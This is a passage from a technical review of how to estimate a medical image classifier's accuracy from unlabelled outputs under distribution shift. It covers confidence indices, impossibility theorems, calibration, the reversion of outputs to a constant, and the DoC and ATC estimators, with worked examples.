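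| (a) Classes draw together | N(0.5, 1) | N(−0.5, 1) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| (b) All logits divided by 4 | N(0.5, 0.5) | N(−0.5, 0.5) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| (c) All logits raised by 2 | N(4, 2) | N(0, 2) | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| (d) 22% of each class takes the other class's scores | 78% N(2, 2), 22% N(−2, 2) | 78% N(−2, 2), 22% N(2, 2) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

When the classes move closer together, as in (a), the index works as intended. CDI_M falls by 0.30 and accuracy by 15 points, exactly as the identity implies. Guan and Zhou describe the same collapse toward the threshold, but CDI_M falls almost twice as much as AUC here, whereas it fell less than a quarter as much as AUC at their site 4.

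The identity holds in (a) because the spread of the logits shrinks along with the distance between the classes, which keeps the classifier calibrated. If the means moved to +0.5 and −0.5 but the standard deviation stayed at 2, accuracy would fall to 0.60 and AUC would fall by 0.28 to 0.64, while CDI_M would fall by only about 0.12, to about 0.57. This is closer to the pattern at site 4, so the classes there may have moved closer together without the spread of their logits shrinking much.

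Dividing every logit by 4 causes a false alarm. No patch's logit changes sign, so every decision stays the same, but CDI_M falls by 0.41, more than it fell when the classes actually moved closer together. Anyone relying on the identity would conclude that accuracy had dropped by 20 points, when the classifier has only become underconfident.

Raising every logit by 2 is more dangerous, because CDI_M goes up while accuracy goes down. The classifier now catches 98% of the tumour patches but classifies half of the normal ones as tumour. CDI_M rises because most tumour patches move further from the threshold, which outweighs the effect of the normal patches that move closer to it. A monitor could detect this change from the share of patches classified as tumour, which rises from 50% to 74%, but that share would also rise if the hospital started to see more tumours.

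In (d), accuracy falls as much as in (a), but CDI_M and everything else that one could compute from the unlabelled outputs stay the same. The classes are the same size and exchange equal shares of their scores, so the pooled histogram does not change. Only the relationship between scores and labels changes. Of the patches with a score of 0.95, 75% now contain tumour, down from 95%.

### Why no label-free method works without assumptions

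Any method that uses only the outputs must give the same answer before and after the swap in (d), so it is wrong at least once. Using the images as well would help only if they had changed, and under concept shift they may not change.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove this formally in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They show that even when one knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the reference data and the exact distribution of inputs in the new data, one can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if one's assumptions leave a single possible relation between input and label in the new data.

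The proof is short. Suppose two different relations are both possible. For some inputs, positives are more common under the first relation than under the second, and for others they are less common. Now take a classifier that predicts "negative" for the former and "positive" for the latter. It makes more errors under the first relation than under the second, although the unlabelled data are the same. No method can return both error rates from the same data. (The theorem is about classifiers in general. Two relations can happen to give one particular classifier the same accuracy.)

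Assuming that the shift is of a familiar kind isn't enough either. Garg and colleagues consider someone who knows that the data have undergone covariate shift or prevalence shift, but not which. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but a simpler one with invented numbers shows the same thing.

Suppose a test flags 90% of tumour patches and 40% of normal patches, and the reference data contain equal numbers of each. The test flags 65% of all patches, and its accuracy is 75%. At a new hospital, it flags only 45% of patches.

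- Under prevalence shift, each class looks the same as before, so the share of tumours must have fallen from 50% to 10%. Accuracy is then 0.63.
- Under covariate shift, a flagged patch is as likely to contain tumour as before (69%), and an unflagged patch is as likely to be normal (86%). Accuracy is then 0.78.

So the same unlabelled observation implies a loss of 12 points under one assumption and a gain of three under the other. Garg and colleagues write that the two answers differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. Both assumptions would have given an accuracy of 0.80 if the test had classified 80% of each class correctly, but one can't count on a classifier being equally accurate on both classes.

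An older result shows that covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example where the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The reference data are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new data are the even-numbered points. The two sets are spread over the line in almost the same way, so comparing the inputs would reveal very little shift. But no point belongs to both sets, so the relation between input and label can stay the same whether the even-numbered points are all labelled 0 or all labelled 1.

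Ben-David and colleagues use constructions like this to show that a learner can fail however much reference data it has. Any classifier it produces has error rates that add up to 1 across the two labellings, so it must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. Their result is about training a classifier, but the same argument applies to estimating the accuracy of an existing one. A classifier that is 90% accurate under one labelling is 10% accurate under the other, and its outputs are identical under both.

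Hospital images pose much the same problem as the odd and even points. No patch from site 4 appears in the reference data, so the covariate-shift assumption alone does not constrain the labels of those patches. We must also assume that similar images have similar labels, and that the reference data contain images similar enough to the new ones.

### Average confidence and its sampling error

The strongest assumption is that the model is calibrated on the new data. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) study the consequences of this assumption in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*. They estimate accuracy as the average confidence of a batch, which equals $(1+\text{CDI}_M)/2$ for a binary classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

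They prove that, under calibration, average confidence is unbiased, meaning its average over many batches equals the model's true accuracy on the new data. They also prove that it is consistent, meaning it gets arbitrarily close to the true accuracy as the batch grows. For a batch of $n$ independent predictions, its variance is at most $1/(4n)$, so its standard error is at most 0.05 for a batch of 100 and about 0.007 for a batch of 5,000.

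The number of correct predictions also varies by chance, even when the scores are fixed. It follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which extends the binomial by letting each prediction have its own probability of being right, in this case its confidence. For three predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the expected number correct is 2.3. The chance that all three are right is $0.9\times0.8\times0.6=0.43$, and the chances that two, one or none are right are 0.44, 0.12 and 0.01.

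Listing the combinations like this soon becomes impossible, since a batch of 100 has more than $10^{30}$ of them. Kivimäki and colleagues instead use a fast algorithm to compute the exact distribution, and take the central 95% of that distribution as an interval for the batch's accuracy. To test the intervals, they drew confidence scores at random, then marked each prediction correct with probability equal to its score. In 10,000 trials at each of five batch sizes from 100 to 500, the intervals contained the actual accuracy about 95% of the time. This procedure guarantees calibrated scores, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real models meet the calibration assumption.

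The next table shows the results of the same reasoning for the invented classifier with logits N(2, 2) and N(−2, 2). These figures are also the author's calculations.

| | Batch of 100 | Batch of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of CDI_M | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| 95% range of CDI_M around its true value | ±0.057 | ±0.008 |
| 95% range of the accuracy implied by CDI_M | ±2.8 points | ±0.4 points |
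| 95% interval for the batch's actual accuracy, given its scores | ±6.6 points | ±0.9 points |

With 100 patches, chance can move CDI_M by up to about 0.057, about as much as it fell at site 4. A hospital that checked its model in batches of 100 could easily miss a change of that size, or see one when nothing had happened. With 5,000 patches, the same fall is about seven times the random variation, but a small clinic might need months to collect that many. The calculation also assumes independent cases, so the real uncertainty is greater for overlapping patches from a few slides.

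A larger batch reduces only the random error. If the model is 15 points overconfident on the new data, as in (d), average confidence will be 15 points too high no matter how many patches one collects, although the interval around it will become narrower.

### When calibration survives a shift

A hospital can check calibration on its reference data, where it has labels, but it is harder to tell whether calibration carries over to new data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives an exact answer for covariate shift.

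They start from the fact that a classifier usually gives the same score to many different inputs. Let $S$ be the score and let $P(Y=1\mid X)$ be the true probability that input $X$ is positive, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. The observed frequency of positives at a given score is the average of this true probability over all the inputs with that score. It is therefore the same in the reference data and the new data if and only if

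$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid S=s\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[P(Y=1\mid X)\mid S=s\right]$$

Dong and colleagues call this the expectation consistency condition. If it holds at every score, the scores mean the same thing in both places.

Suppose two kinds of patch receive a tumour probability of 0.7, and 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second contain tumour. If both kinds are equally common, 70% of the patches with this score contain tumour, and the score is calibrated. If the new hospital has three patches of the second kind for each one of the first, the figure drops to 60%. The score is now ten percentage points too high, although the relation between image and label has not changed.

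The condition is much weaker than a requirement that the inputs have the same distribution. The new hospital could have very different images, as long as the average true probability at each score stayed the same. Dong and colleagues give an example with a single input that is centred on −0.5 in the reference data and on +0.5 in the new data. The score and the true probability depend only on the input's distance from zero, so all inputs with the same score also have the same true probability. The shift therefore makes no difference to calibration. (In this example the score is wrong in both places: where it is 0.75, the true probability is 0.5. The condition ensures that calibration stays as good or as bad as it was.)

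A model always satisfies the condition if its score equals the true probability for each individual input. Every input with a score of 0.7 then has a true probability of 0.7, however the mix of inputs changes. A model that is calibrated only on average may fail the condition when the mix changes.

Experiments by Kivimäki and colleagues show how much this can matter. They generated data with two features and arranged the positives in a ring, then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60% without changing the relation between features and label. They recalibrated each model on reference data before the shift and estimated its accuracy from batches of 500.

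Logistic regression can only separate the classes with a straight line, which cannot follow a ring. After recalibration, it had a calibration error of 0.1% and an accuracy of 80% on the original mix. At the largest shift, its accuracy was 52%, but its average confidence still implied an accuracy of about 79%. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, can follow the ring. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, and the accuracy estimates were off by only one point on average. Both models looked well calibrated before the shift, so a calibration check on the reference data would not have shown which one to trust.

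Across the seven types of model in this experiment, the error of the accuracy estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the calibration error on the shifted data. In a second experiment, where a straight line did separate the classes well, the correlation was 0.98 and the estimates were off by 1.3 points on average. These were simple simulated data with no concept shift.

Calibration often fails badly on real images. Dong and colleagues trained three neural networks on two collections of handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Calibration errors ranged from 62% to 81%. For a model that is overconfident throughout, an error of 62% means average confidence exceeds accuracy by 62 points. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by a constant chosen on the reference data, reduced the errors by less than four points.

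Dong and colleagues also turned their condition into a training objective, which penalises differences between the two sides of the equation at each score. This reduced the errors on the house numbers to between 22% and 38%. The method needs the true probability for each input, which nobody knows, so the network learns an estimate of it from the reference labels. That estimate may be poor on unfamiliar images. When the team calibrated the same types of network with labels from the house numbers instead, the error was about 1% or less.

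## Which shifts lower confidence and which leave confident errors

An output monitor depends on confidence falling when accuracy falls. With PathGen-CLIP at site 4 this happened only weakly, and the digit classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested on house numbers stayed far too confident. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large benchmark of how shifted data affect accuracy and calibration. Later studies give some idea of why some shifts lower confidence and others barely change it. Much depends on how the new inputs affect a network's internal features.

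### Outputs that drift to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) defines the optimal constant solution as the output that would minimise average loss on the training data if a network had to give the same output for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, this output is the share of each class in the training data. For example, if 30% of the training patches contain tumour, the optimal constant solution is a tumour probability of 0.30.

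Kang and colleagues propose that a network's outputs tend to move toward this constant as inputs become less like the training data. They tested the idea on eight datasets, with shifts such as corrupted photographs, sketches of everyday objects, skin images from another country and product reviews by new users. They measured each shift much as C2ST does, by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. As this classifier's score rose, the network's outputs moved closer to the constant. The trend held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

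The even split between classes could also be explained by networks simply producing smaller numbers on unfamiliar inputs, since logits near zero give the same result. To check this, the team trained some networks to predict a mean and a variance instead of a class. The predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if the network reverts to the constant but not if its outputs simply shrink.

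The proposed mechanism starts inside a single layer. A layer multiplies the features $\phi(x)$ it receives by a weight matrix $W$, adds a bias $b$ that is the same for every input, and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$. If $g$ stands for all the later layers, the output is

$$f(x) = g\big(\sigma(W\phi(x)+b)\big)$$

After training, the features of familiar inputs lie mostly in the few directions that $W$ amplifies. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller, and this shrinkage accumulates across layers. If $W\phi(x)$ were zero, the output would be $g(\sigma(b))$, which does not depend on the input. Kang and colleagues measured each step in networks that classify digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the features shrank in the later layers and a smaller share of them lay in the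 amplified directions. The output from the biases alone was close to the optimal constant. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

They also prove a version of this for simplified networks. Training pushes these networks, when deep and wide, toward weight matrices that pass on little more than a single direction. If the features of new inputs have almost no component along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. The last layer's bias depends only on the labels of the training points nearest the decision boundary. It approximates the constant if positives are about as common among those points as in the whole training set.

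Not all shifts move the output toward the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits adversarially, choosing small pixel changes to make the classifier fail, the outputs moved away from the constant and the features grew instead of shrinking. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces reverted to the constant when the team blurred the images, but not when they added impulse noise (isolated bright and dark pixels). The noise made it predict higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A shift that resembles evidence for one answer can therefore push the output toward that answer.

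The evidence from text is weak because it comes from a single dataset of reviews, and the shifted set contained only reviews that the classifier got wrong. Classifiers are usually less confident on their errors even without a shift. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their shift score, like other measures of input shift, can be high even when the network handles the new data well.

### Where the constant lies

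The location of the constant matters a great deal for a monitor that looks for predictions collapsing toward the threshold. The constant's margin is $|\pi_{\text{train}}-t|$, where $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the share of positives in the training data and $t$ is the threshold. With balanced training classes and a threshold of 0.5, the margin is zero, so predictions that revert to the constant also collapse toward the threshold. With 1% positives and the same threshold, the constant is 0.01 and its margin is 0.49, almost the largest possible.

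The table below follows one tumour patch through two classifiers, using invented numbers. Each classifier's logit is a constant plus a term that depends on the image. The constant alone would give a probability equal to the share of tumours in the training data, so it is 0 for the balanced classifier and −4.6 for the other. Before the shift, both classifiers give the patch a 0.95 probability of being a tumour.

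| Share of the image-dependent part that remains | Trained on 50% tumour | Trained on 1% tumour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

As the image-dependent part shrinks, the balanced classifier becomes less confident but still predicts tumour until that part reaches zero. Shrinkage alone doesn't cause errors here, so the drop in confidence is a false alarm, as in the earlier example where all logits were divided by 4. Errors appear only if the features also lose the information that separates the classes, which seems likely when they no longer match what the network learned.

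In the classifier trained on 1% tumour patches, shrinkage alone is enough to produce confident errors. At half strength the tumour patch is already a false negative, and at a quarter it is a confident error with a margin of 0.44. The predicted tumour probability for normal patches stays near 0.01. As the shift grows, CDI_M therefore approaches 0.98 while the classifier misses every tumour, and a monitor set to alert when the margin falls would not be triggered. The share of patches classified as tumour would drop to zero, but where tumours are rare that share was already tiny before the shift.

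The probability a network reverts to depends on the class balance in its training data, not the balance at the hospital. Developers often balance the classes on purpose, as Koh and colleagues did with the Camelyon17 patches, and a network trained on such data would revert to 0.5 even where fewer than 1% of patches contain tumour. The decision threshold matters just as much, since a network trained on 10% positives and used at a threshold of 0.1 would revert to exactly that threshold.

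The explanation for reversion to 0.5 is hard to apply to PathGen-CLIP, even though its ambiguous probabilities at site 4, such as 47% for tumour, look like such reversion. The model learned to match images with captions, so it has no training share of tumours to revert to. It also rescales every image vector to length 1, which would undo any shrinkage. If its biases did dominate, all patches would have roughly the same vector, but that vector wouldn't necessarily be equally similar to the two sentences.

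### Rising confidence far from the data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a result that seems to contradict what Kang and colleagues found five years later. ReLU, a common choice for the non-linear function in each layer, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network built from such layers divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input.

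Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. Within that region, every logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows without limit, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

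Suppose, for example, that the logit of a binary classifier is $0.8\alpha-1$ along such a line. At $\alpha=1$ the probability is 0.45, at $\alpha=5$ it is 0.95, and at $\alpha=10$ it is 0.999. Temperature scaling only delays this. Dividing the logit by 2 means that the probability reaches 0.999 at an $\alpha$ of about 19 instead of 10. A rule that rejects predictions with low confidence won't catch these inputs either. (Hein and colleagues also show that the problem is specific to the architecture. Networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far away.)

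The theorem is about ReLU networks, but many recent networks use smoother functions such as GELU. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

Both results can be true because they concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues scale up the input, and the image-dependent part of the logit grows with it. Kang and colleagues study inputs of ordinary size but unfamiliar content, for which the image-dependent part shrinks because the features align poorly with the directions the weights amplify. Their proof assumes that no input has a norm greater than 1, which excludes the scaled-up inputs in Hein and colleagues' proof. The exceptions to reversion also fit this account, since the features grew for both the adversarial digits and the noisy faces.

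Pixel values in real images can't grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested the construction on networks trained for four image datasets, multiplying random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The typical factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across the datasets. When they then cut the pixels back to the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the results still had a confidence above 95%. Valid noise images can therefore receive high confidence, although a hospital is unlikely to encounter one by accident.

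On more ordinary unfamiliar images, their measurements are consistent with partial reversion. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 0.99 on new digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.49 on grey-scale photographs. The last three sets contain no digits, so high confidence on them is unwarranted, and complete reversion would give about 0.10. Of these three sets, the letters look most like the training data and received the highest confidence.

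A change to the training procedure had the same problem. Hein and colleagues trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, including noise adjusted to raise confidence as much as possible. In a network that sorts photographs into ten types of object, this cut average confidence on images of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26. On photographs of other objects, which resemble the training data, average confidence fell only from 0.76 to 0.74.

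### New subtypes of familiar classes

Shifts that leave an image looking ordinary should then be the hardest to detect from the outputs. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, examined one such shift by training networks to recognise broad categories and testing them on subtypes missing from the training data. For example, a network that has learned "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars might have to classify a ship. The photograph is clear and the correct answer is still "vehicle". Similarly, a tumour classifier might be given a tumour type that was absent from its training data.

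They used four sources of images:

- ImageNet, with 25 categories, 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones.
- BREEDS, a benchmark that splits ImageNet categories into familiar and new subtypes, with one task for living things and one for objects.
- iNaturalist, with 25 biological orders and 3,427 species held back for testing.
- CIFAR-100, a set of very small images in 20 categories.

In tests of up to five network designs per dataset, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on ImageNet, BREEDS and CIFAR-100, and by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in percent. The last column shows the calibration error on the new subtypes, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

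| | Accuracy, familiar → new subtypes | Confidence, familiar → new subtypes | Calibration error, before → after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 21.7 → 17.8 |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 27.6 → 19.6 |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 26.5 → 18.7 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 19.3 → 8.3 |

On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 30 points but average confidence fell by only 11, so a monitor that used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have missed 19 points of the loss. $G$, the excess of confidence over accuracy, rose by those 19 points. The share detected was even smaller at site 4, where the fall in CDI_M implied a loss of about three points and the actual loss was probably nearer 20.

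An 11-point fall in average confidence is easy to detect if every image comes from a new subtype. In practice, new subtypes would be mixed with familiar ones. If they made up a tenth of the ImageNet batch, accuracy would drop by three points and average confidence by about one, which ordinary variation between batches could hide.

Kang and colleagues also used the two BREEDS tasks and counted them among the cases where outputs move toward the constant. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that confidence fell in both tasks. But with 17 equally common categories of living things, the constant gives each about 6%, while Su and colleagues measured an average confidence of 84%. Reversion correctly predicts that confidence falls but gives almost no indication of how far.

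### Visible damage compared with unfamiliar content

Su and colleagues tested whether confidence always falls this little when accuracy drops sharply, whatever the cause. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to the familiar images at five levels of severity. For each type, they estimated the severity at which accuracy fell as far as it had for new subtypes, then compared the loss of confidence. Averaged over the ImageNet, BREEDS and iNaturalist tasks, ResNet-50's confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 points on new subtypes.

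The difference went in the same direction on every dataset, from 23.1 against 16.2 points on the BREEDS objects to 8.3 against 3.8 on iNaturalist. The iNaturalist comparison uses only three types of corruption because the others did too much damage even at the lowest severity. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, so confidence fell only about 60% as much as accuracy even when the damage was visible, and about 35% as much for new subtypes.

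Overconfidence on new subtypes tended to be lower for categories with more subtypes in training, with a rank correlation of −0.82 across the 25 ImageNet categories. Dogs, with 117 subtypes, stayed well calibrated on new breeds, while predictions for categories with few subtypes were the most overconfident. In a controlled test, Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four while keeping the number of images fixed. The difference in calibration error between new and familiar subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points, so variety in the training data evidently helps even without more images.

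Broader pretraining also helped. The networks in the main experiment started from random weights. When Su and colleagues used a network pretrained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, confidence fell by 14.5 points on the new subtypes instead of 11.2, with almost the same loss of accuracy. The difference in calibration error fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points. They did not test vision-language models, so it is unclear whether PathGen-CLIP, with its millions of captioned images, would do better still.

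### Clouds over satellite images

Visible damage to an image does not reliably lower confidence in every kind of model. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) examined 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. Eight were geospatial foundation models, trained on large collections of satellite and aerial images for use in many tasks. Most of the others were trained on everyday photographs. The team froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its vectors, and added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

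On clean images from four classification datasets, geospatial encoders and encoders trained on everyday photographs had nearly the same accuracy (0.84 to 0.85) and calibration error (0.03 to 0.04). Under cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34 at the third level and 0.15 at the fifth, and almost all of the models became overconfident. At the third level, calibration error averaged 0.40 for the geospatial models and 0.24 for those trained on everyday photographs. These figures imply that average confidence at that level was at most about 0.7, so it may have dropped noticeably, but accuracy had fallen by 50 points.

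Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the geospatial encoders are too rigid. They measured how similarly each encoder arranged the images relative to one another before and after corruption, with 1 meaning no change. The geospatial encoders averaged about 0.82 and the others about 0.61. In the geospatial group, confidence in a prediction hardly depended on how far the image's vector had moved. For these encoders, about 14% of the test images had vectors that moved more than the median and received a wrong prediction with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for the other encoders.

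This is almost the reverse of what Kang and colleagues observed. When reversion occurs, the features of unfamiliar inputs shrink, and confidence falls as a result. A rigid encoder keeps the features of a clouded image close to their original arrangement, so the classifier on top tends to stay confident even though the information needed to classify the image is gone.

The evidence that rigidity is the cause is only correlational. Rigidity correlated positively with the increase in calibration error in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, but the median rank correlation was a modest 0.39, and the combinations are not independent because they all use the same encoders. One geospatial encoder, Panopticon, was rigid but the least overconfident of all. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training method, so the satellite images may not be responsible for the difference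 between them.

### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's logits by a constant, is the obvious remedy for overconfidence, but a hospital can normally fit that constant only on its reference data. When Su and colleagues fitted it on familiar subtypes, calibration error on new subtypes fell by 18% to 57% but remained between 8 and 20 points, compared with 1 to 2 on the familiar ones. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, did slightly better on ImageNet and worse on the other three datasets. Fitting the constant on the new subtypes would have closed most of the gap, but that requires knowing which images are new.

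Temperature scaling did not reduce calibration error on the satellite images. At the third level of cloud, the error rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the geospatial encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues note that Ovadia and colleagues reported the same kind of failure in 2019.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because their networks were not equally well calibrated before the shift. On iNaturalist, the network was overconfident by about 10 points on familiar species. Temperature scaling corrected that, and the correction carried over to the new species. The satellite classifiers were almost calibrated on clean images, which left little to correct. But on the BREEDS living things, calibration error on the new subtypes fell by 8 points, although the network had been only about 4 points overconfident on familiar ones. Temperature scaling therefore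 also removed some of the overconfidence that the new subtypes had caused. Most of it remained, as the gap in calibration error between new and familiar subtypes fell only from 23.1 to 17.4 points.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried averaging five separately trained classifiers, which helped somewhat under moderate cloud but made calibration worse at the highest severity for one encoder. They then replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself. This roughly halved calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A hospital using this method would get better probabilities in an emergency but worse ones in everyday use.

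### Deferring the least confident cases

Confidence scores can be inaccurate as probabilities and still be useful for ranking cases. A laboratory could use selective prediction, accepting the classifier's most confident predictions and sending the other cases to a pathologist. This works as long as errors are concentrated among the least confident cases.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how well it works by comparing a classifier with a perfect ordering, in which every correct prediction comes before every wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$ and it keeps a share $c$ of the cases, the best possible accuracy on those cases is

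$$\text{best accuracy} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a\end{cases}$$

If a classifier that is 80% accurate deferred a tenth of its cases, and all of those were errors, its accuracy on the rest would be 89%. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, deferring the least confident tenth would leave accuracy at 80%.

Rabanser and Papernot applied this comparison to simulated data, corrupted photographs and the Camelyon17 tissue slides, with Camelyon17 test images from a hospital absent from training. As the shifts became stronger, the classifiers fell further below the best possible curve, because wrong predictions increasingly ranked among the most confident ones. PathGen-CLIP, however, stayed well separated at site 5 of Camelyon17. The same collection can therefore produce confident errors in one model and good separation in another, so the change of hospital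 alone does not determine what happens to confidence.

Recalibration can't repair a bad ordering if it preserves the order of the cases, because the same cases stay at the bottom. Temperature scaling always preserves the order in a binary classifier with a threshold of 0.5, so it has no effect on which cases the laboratory defers. With more than two classes it can reorder some cases, but when Rabanser and Papernot tried it on ordinary photographs without any shift, it improved calibration and left the distance from the best curve largely unchanged. Averaging several independently trained networks helped more, because it changes the order.

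Su and colleagues also found that confidence separated correct from wrong predictions less well on new subtypes. They measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is an AUC with correctness as the label. It fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets and by 0.05 on iNaturalist. Confidence also distinguished new images from familiar ones poorly. A cut-off that flagged 5% of the familiar images caught only 12% to 16% of the new ones on ImageNet and BREEDS, and 6% on iNaturalist.

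On the satellite images, the benefit of deferring the least confident 10% shrank to zero as the corruption grew more severe, and turned slightly negative for a few encoders. Part of this decline was inevitable because the largest possible gain falls with accuracy. By the formula above, deferring a tenth of cases can add at most 9.3 points at an accuracy of 0.84, 3.8 points at 0.34 and 1.7 points at 0.15. A gain near zero under the heaviest cloud is therefore weak evidence that the confidence ordering had failed.

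Lehmann and colleagues also report a measure that allows for this, the area between the classifier's error curve and that of a perfect ordering. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth, so the ordering did get much worse. It still reached 0.148 under motion blur, which reduced accuracy less.

If outputs revert to a constant, developers can choose a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer is to abstain. As the team added noise to photographs, these networks abstained more often. On four datasets, they earned more reward than ordinary classifiers, by a margin that grew with the shift.

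However, the ordinary classifiers in that comparison had no practical way to abstain. With these rewards, naming a class scores better than abstaining only if the class is correct more than 80% of the time, so a fairer comparison would have had them abstain whenever their confidence was below 0.8. That rule would still have missed many errors on the new subtypes in the study by Su and colleagues, where ResNet-50's average confidence stayed above 0.8 on three of the four tasks in the table.

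## Estimating accuracy and other metrics from unlabelled outputs

A classifier's average confidence usually falls when its accuracy falls, but often by much less. A hospital with labelled reference data can correct for part of this difference. Several methods do this to estimate accuracy, or another performance measure, on the new data. They differ in how they use the reference labels and in what must stay the same between the reference data and the new data for the estimate to be right.

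### Three estimates from the same predictions

Suppose a binary classifier gets eight of ten reference cases right, and a hospital wants to know how accurate it is on ten new cases. These are its invented confidences:

- Reference cases: 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55
- New cases: 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55, 0.50

The simplest estimate is the average confidence on the new cases, 0.67. It needs no reference data, but it is right only if the classifier is calibrated on the new cases.

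Difference of confidences (DoC) estimates accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy on the reference data. Average confidence was 0.795 on the reference cases, so it fell by 0.125, which gives an estimate of 0.80 − 0.125 = 0.675. DoC uses only the gap between confidence and accuracy, $G$, from the reference data, so it allows for a classifier that is always ten points overconfident, but not for one that becomes more overconfident on new data. At site 4, it would probably have missed most of PathGen-CLIP's loss of accuracy.

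Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *LEAP*, describe a version of DoC that replaces the subtraction with a regression. One draws many samples from the reference data, preferably with shifts like those expected later, and fits a line that predicts the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. The slope then depends on which reference predictions were wrong. If the errors in the example were the cases at 0.60 and 0.55, random resampling would give a slope of about 2.4 and an estimate of 0.50. If they were the cases at 0.95 and 0.70, the slope would be about −0.3 and the estimate 0.84. (Ten cases are far too few to fit such a line, but a few hundred cases with few errors among them can cause the same problem.)

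Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in the same paper in which they proved that no label-free method works without assumptions. ATC uses a confidence cut-off chosen so that the share of reference cases above it equals the accuracy on the reference data. Here eight of the ten cases must lie above it, so any cut-off from 0.60 to just below 0.70 works. The estimated accuracy on the new data is the share of new cases above the same cut-off, which is five out of ten, or 0.50. This estimate is right if the share still equals the accuracy on the new data, even if some predictions above the cut-off are wrong.

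The estimate of 0.50 is so much lower because ATC counts every case above the cut-off as correct and every case below it as incorrect. The table below compares ATC's count of correct predictions with the sum of the confidences, which is the expected number of correct predictions if the classifier is calibrated.

| | Reference cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
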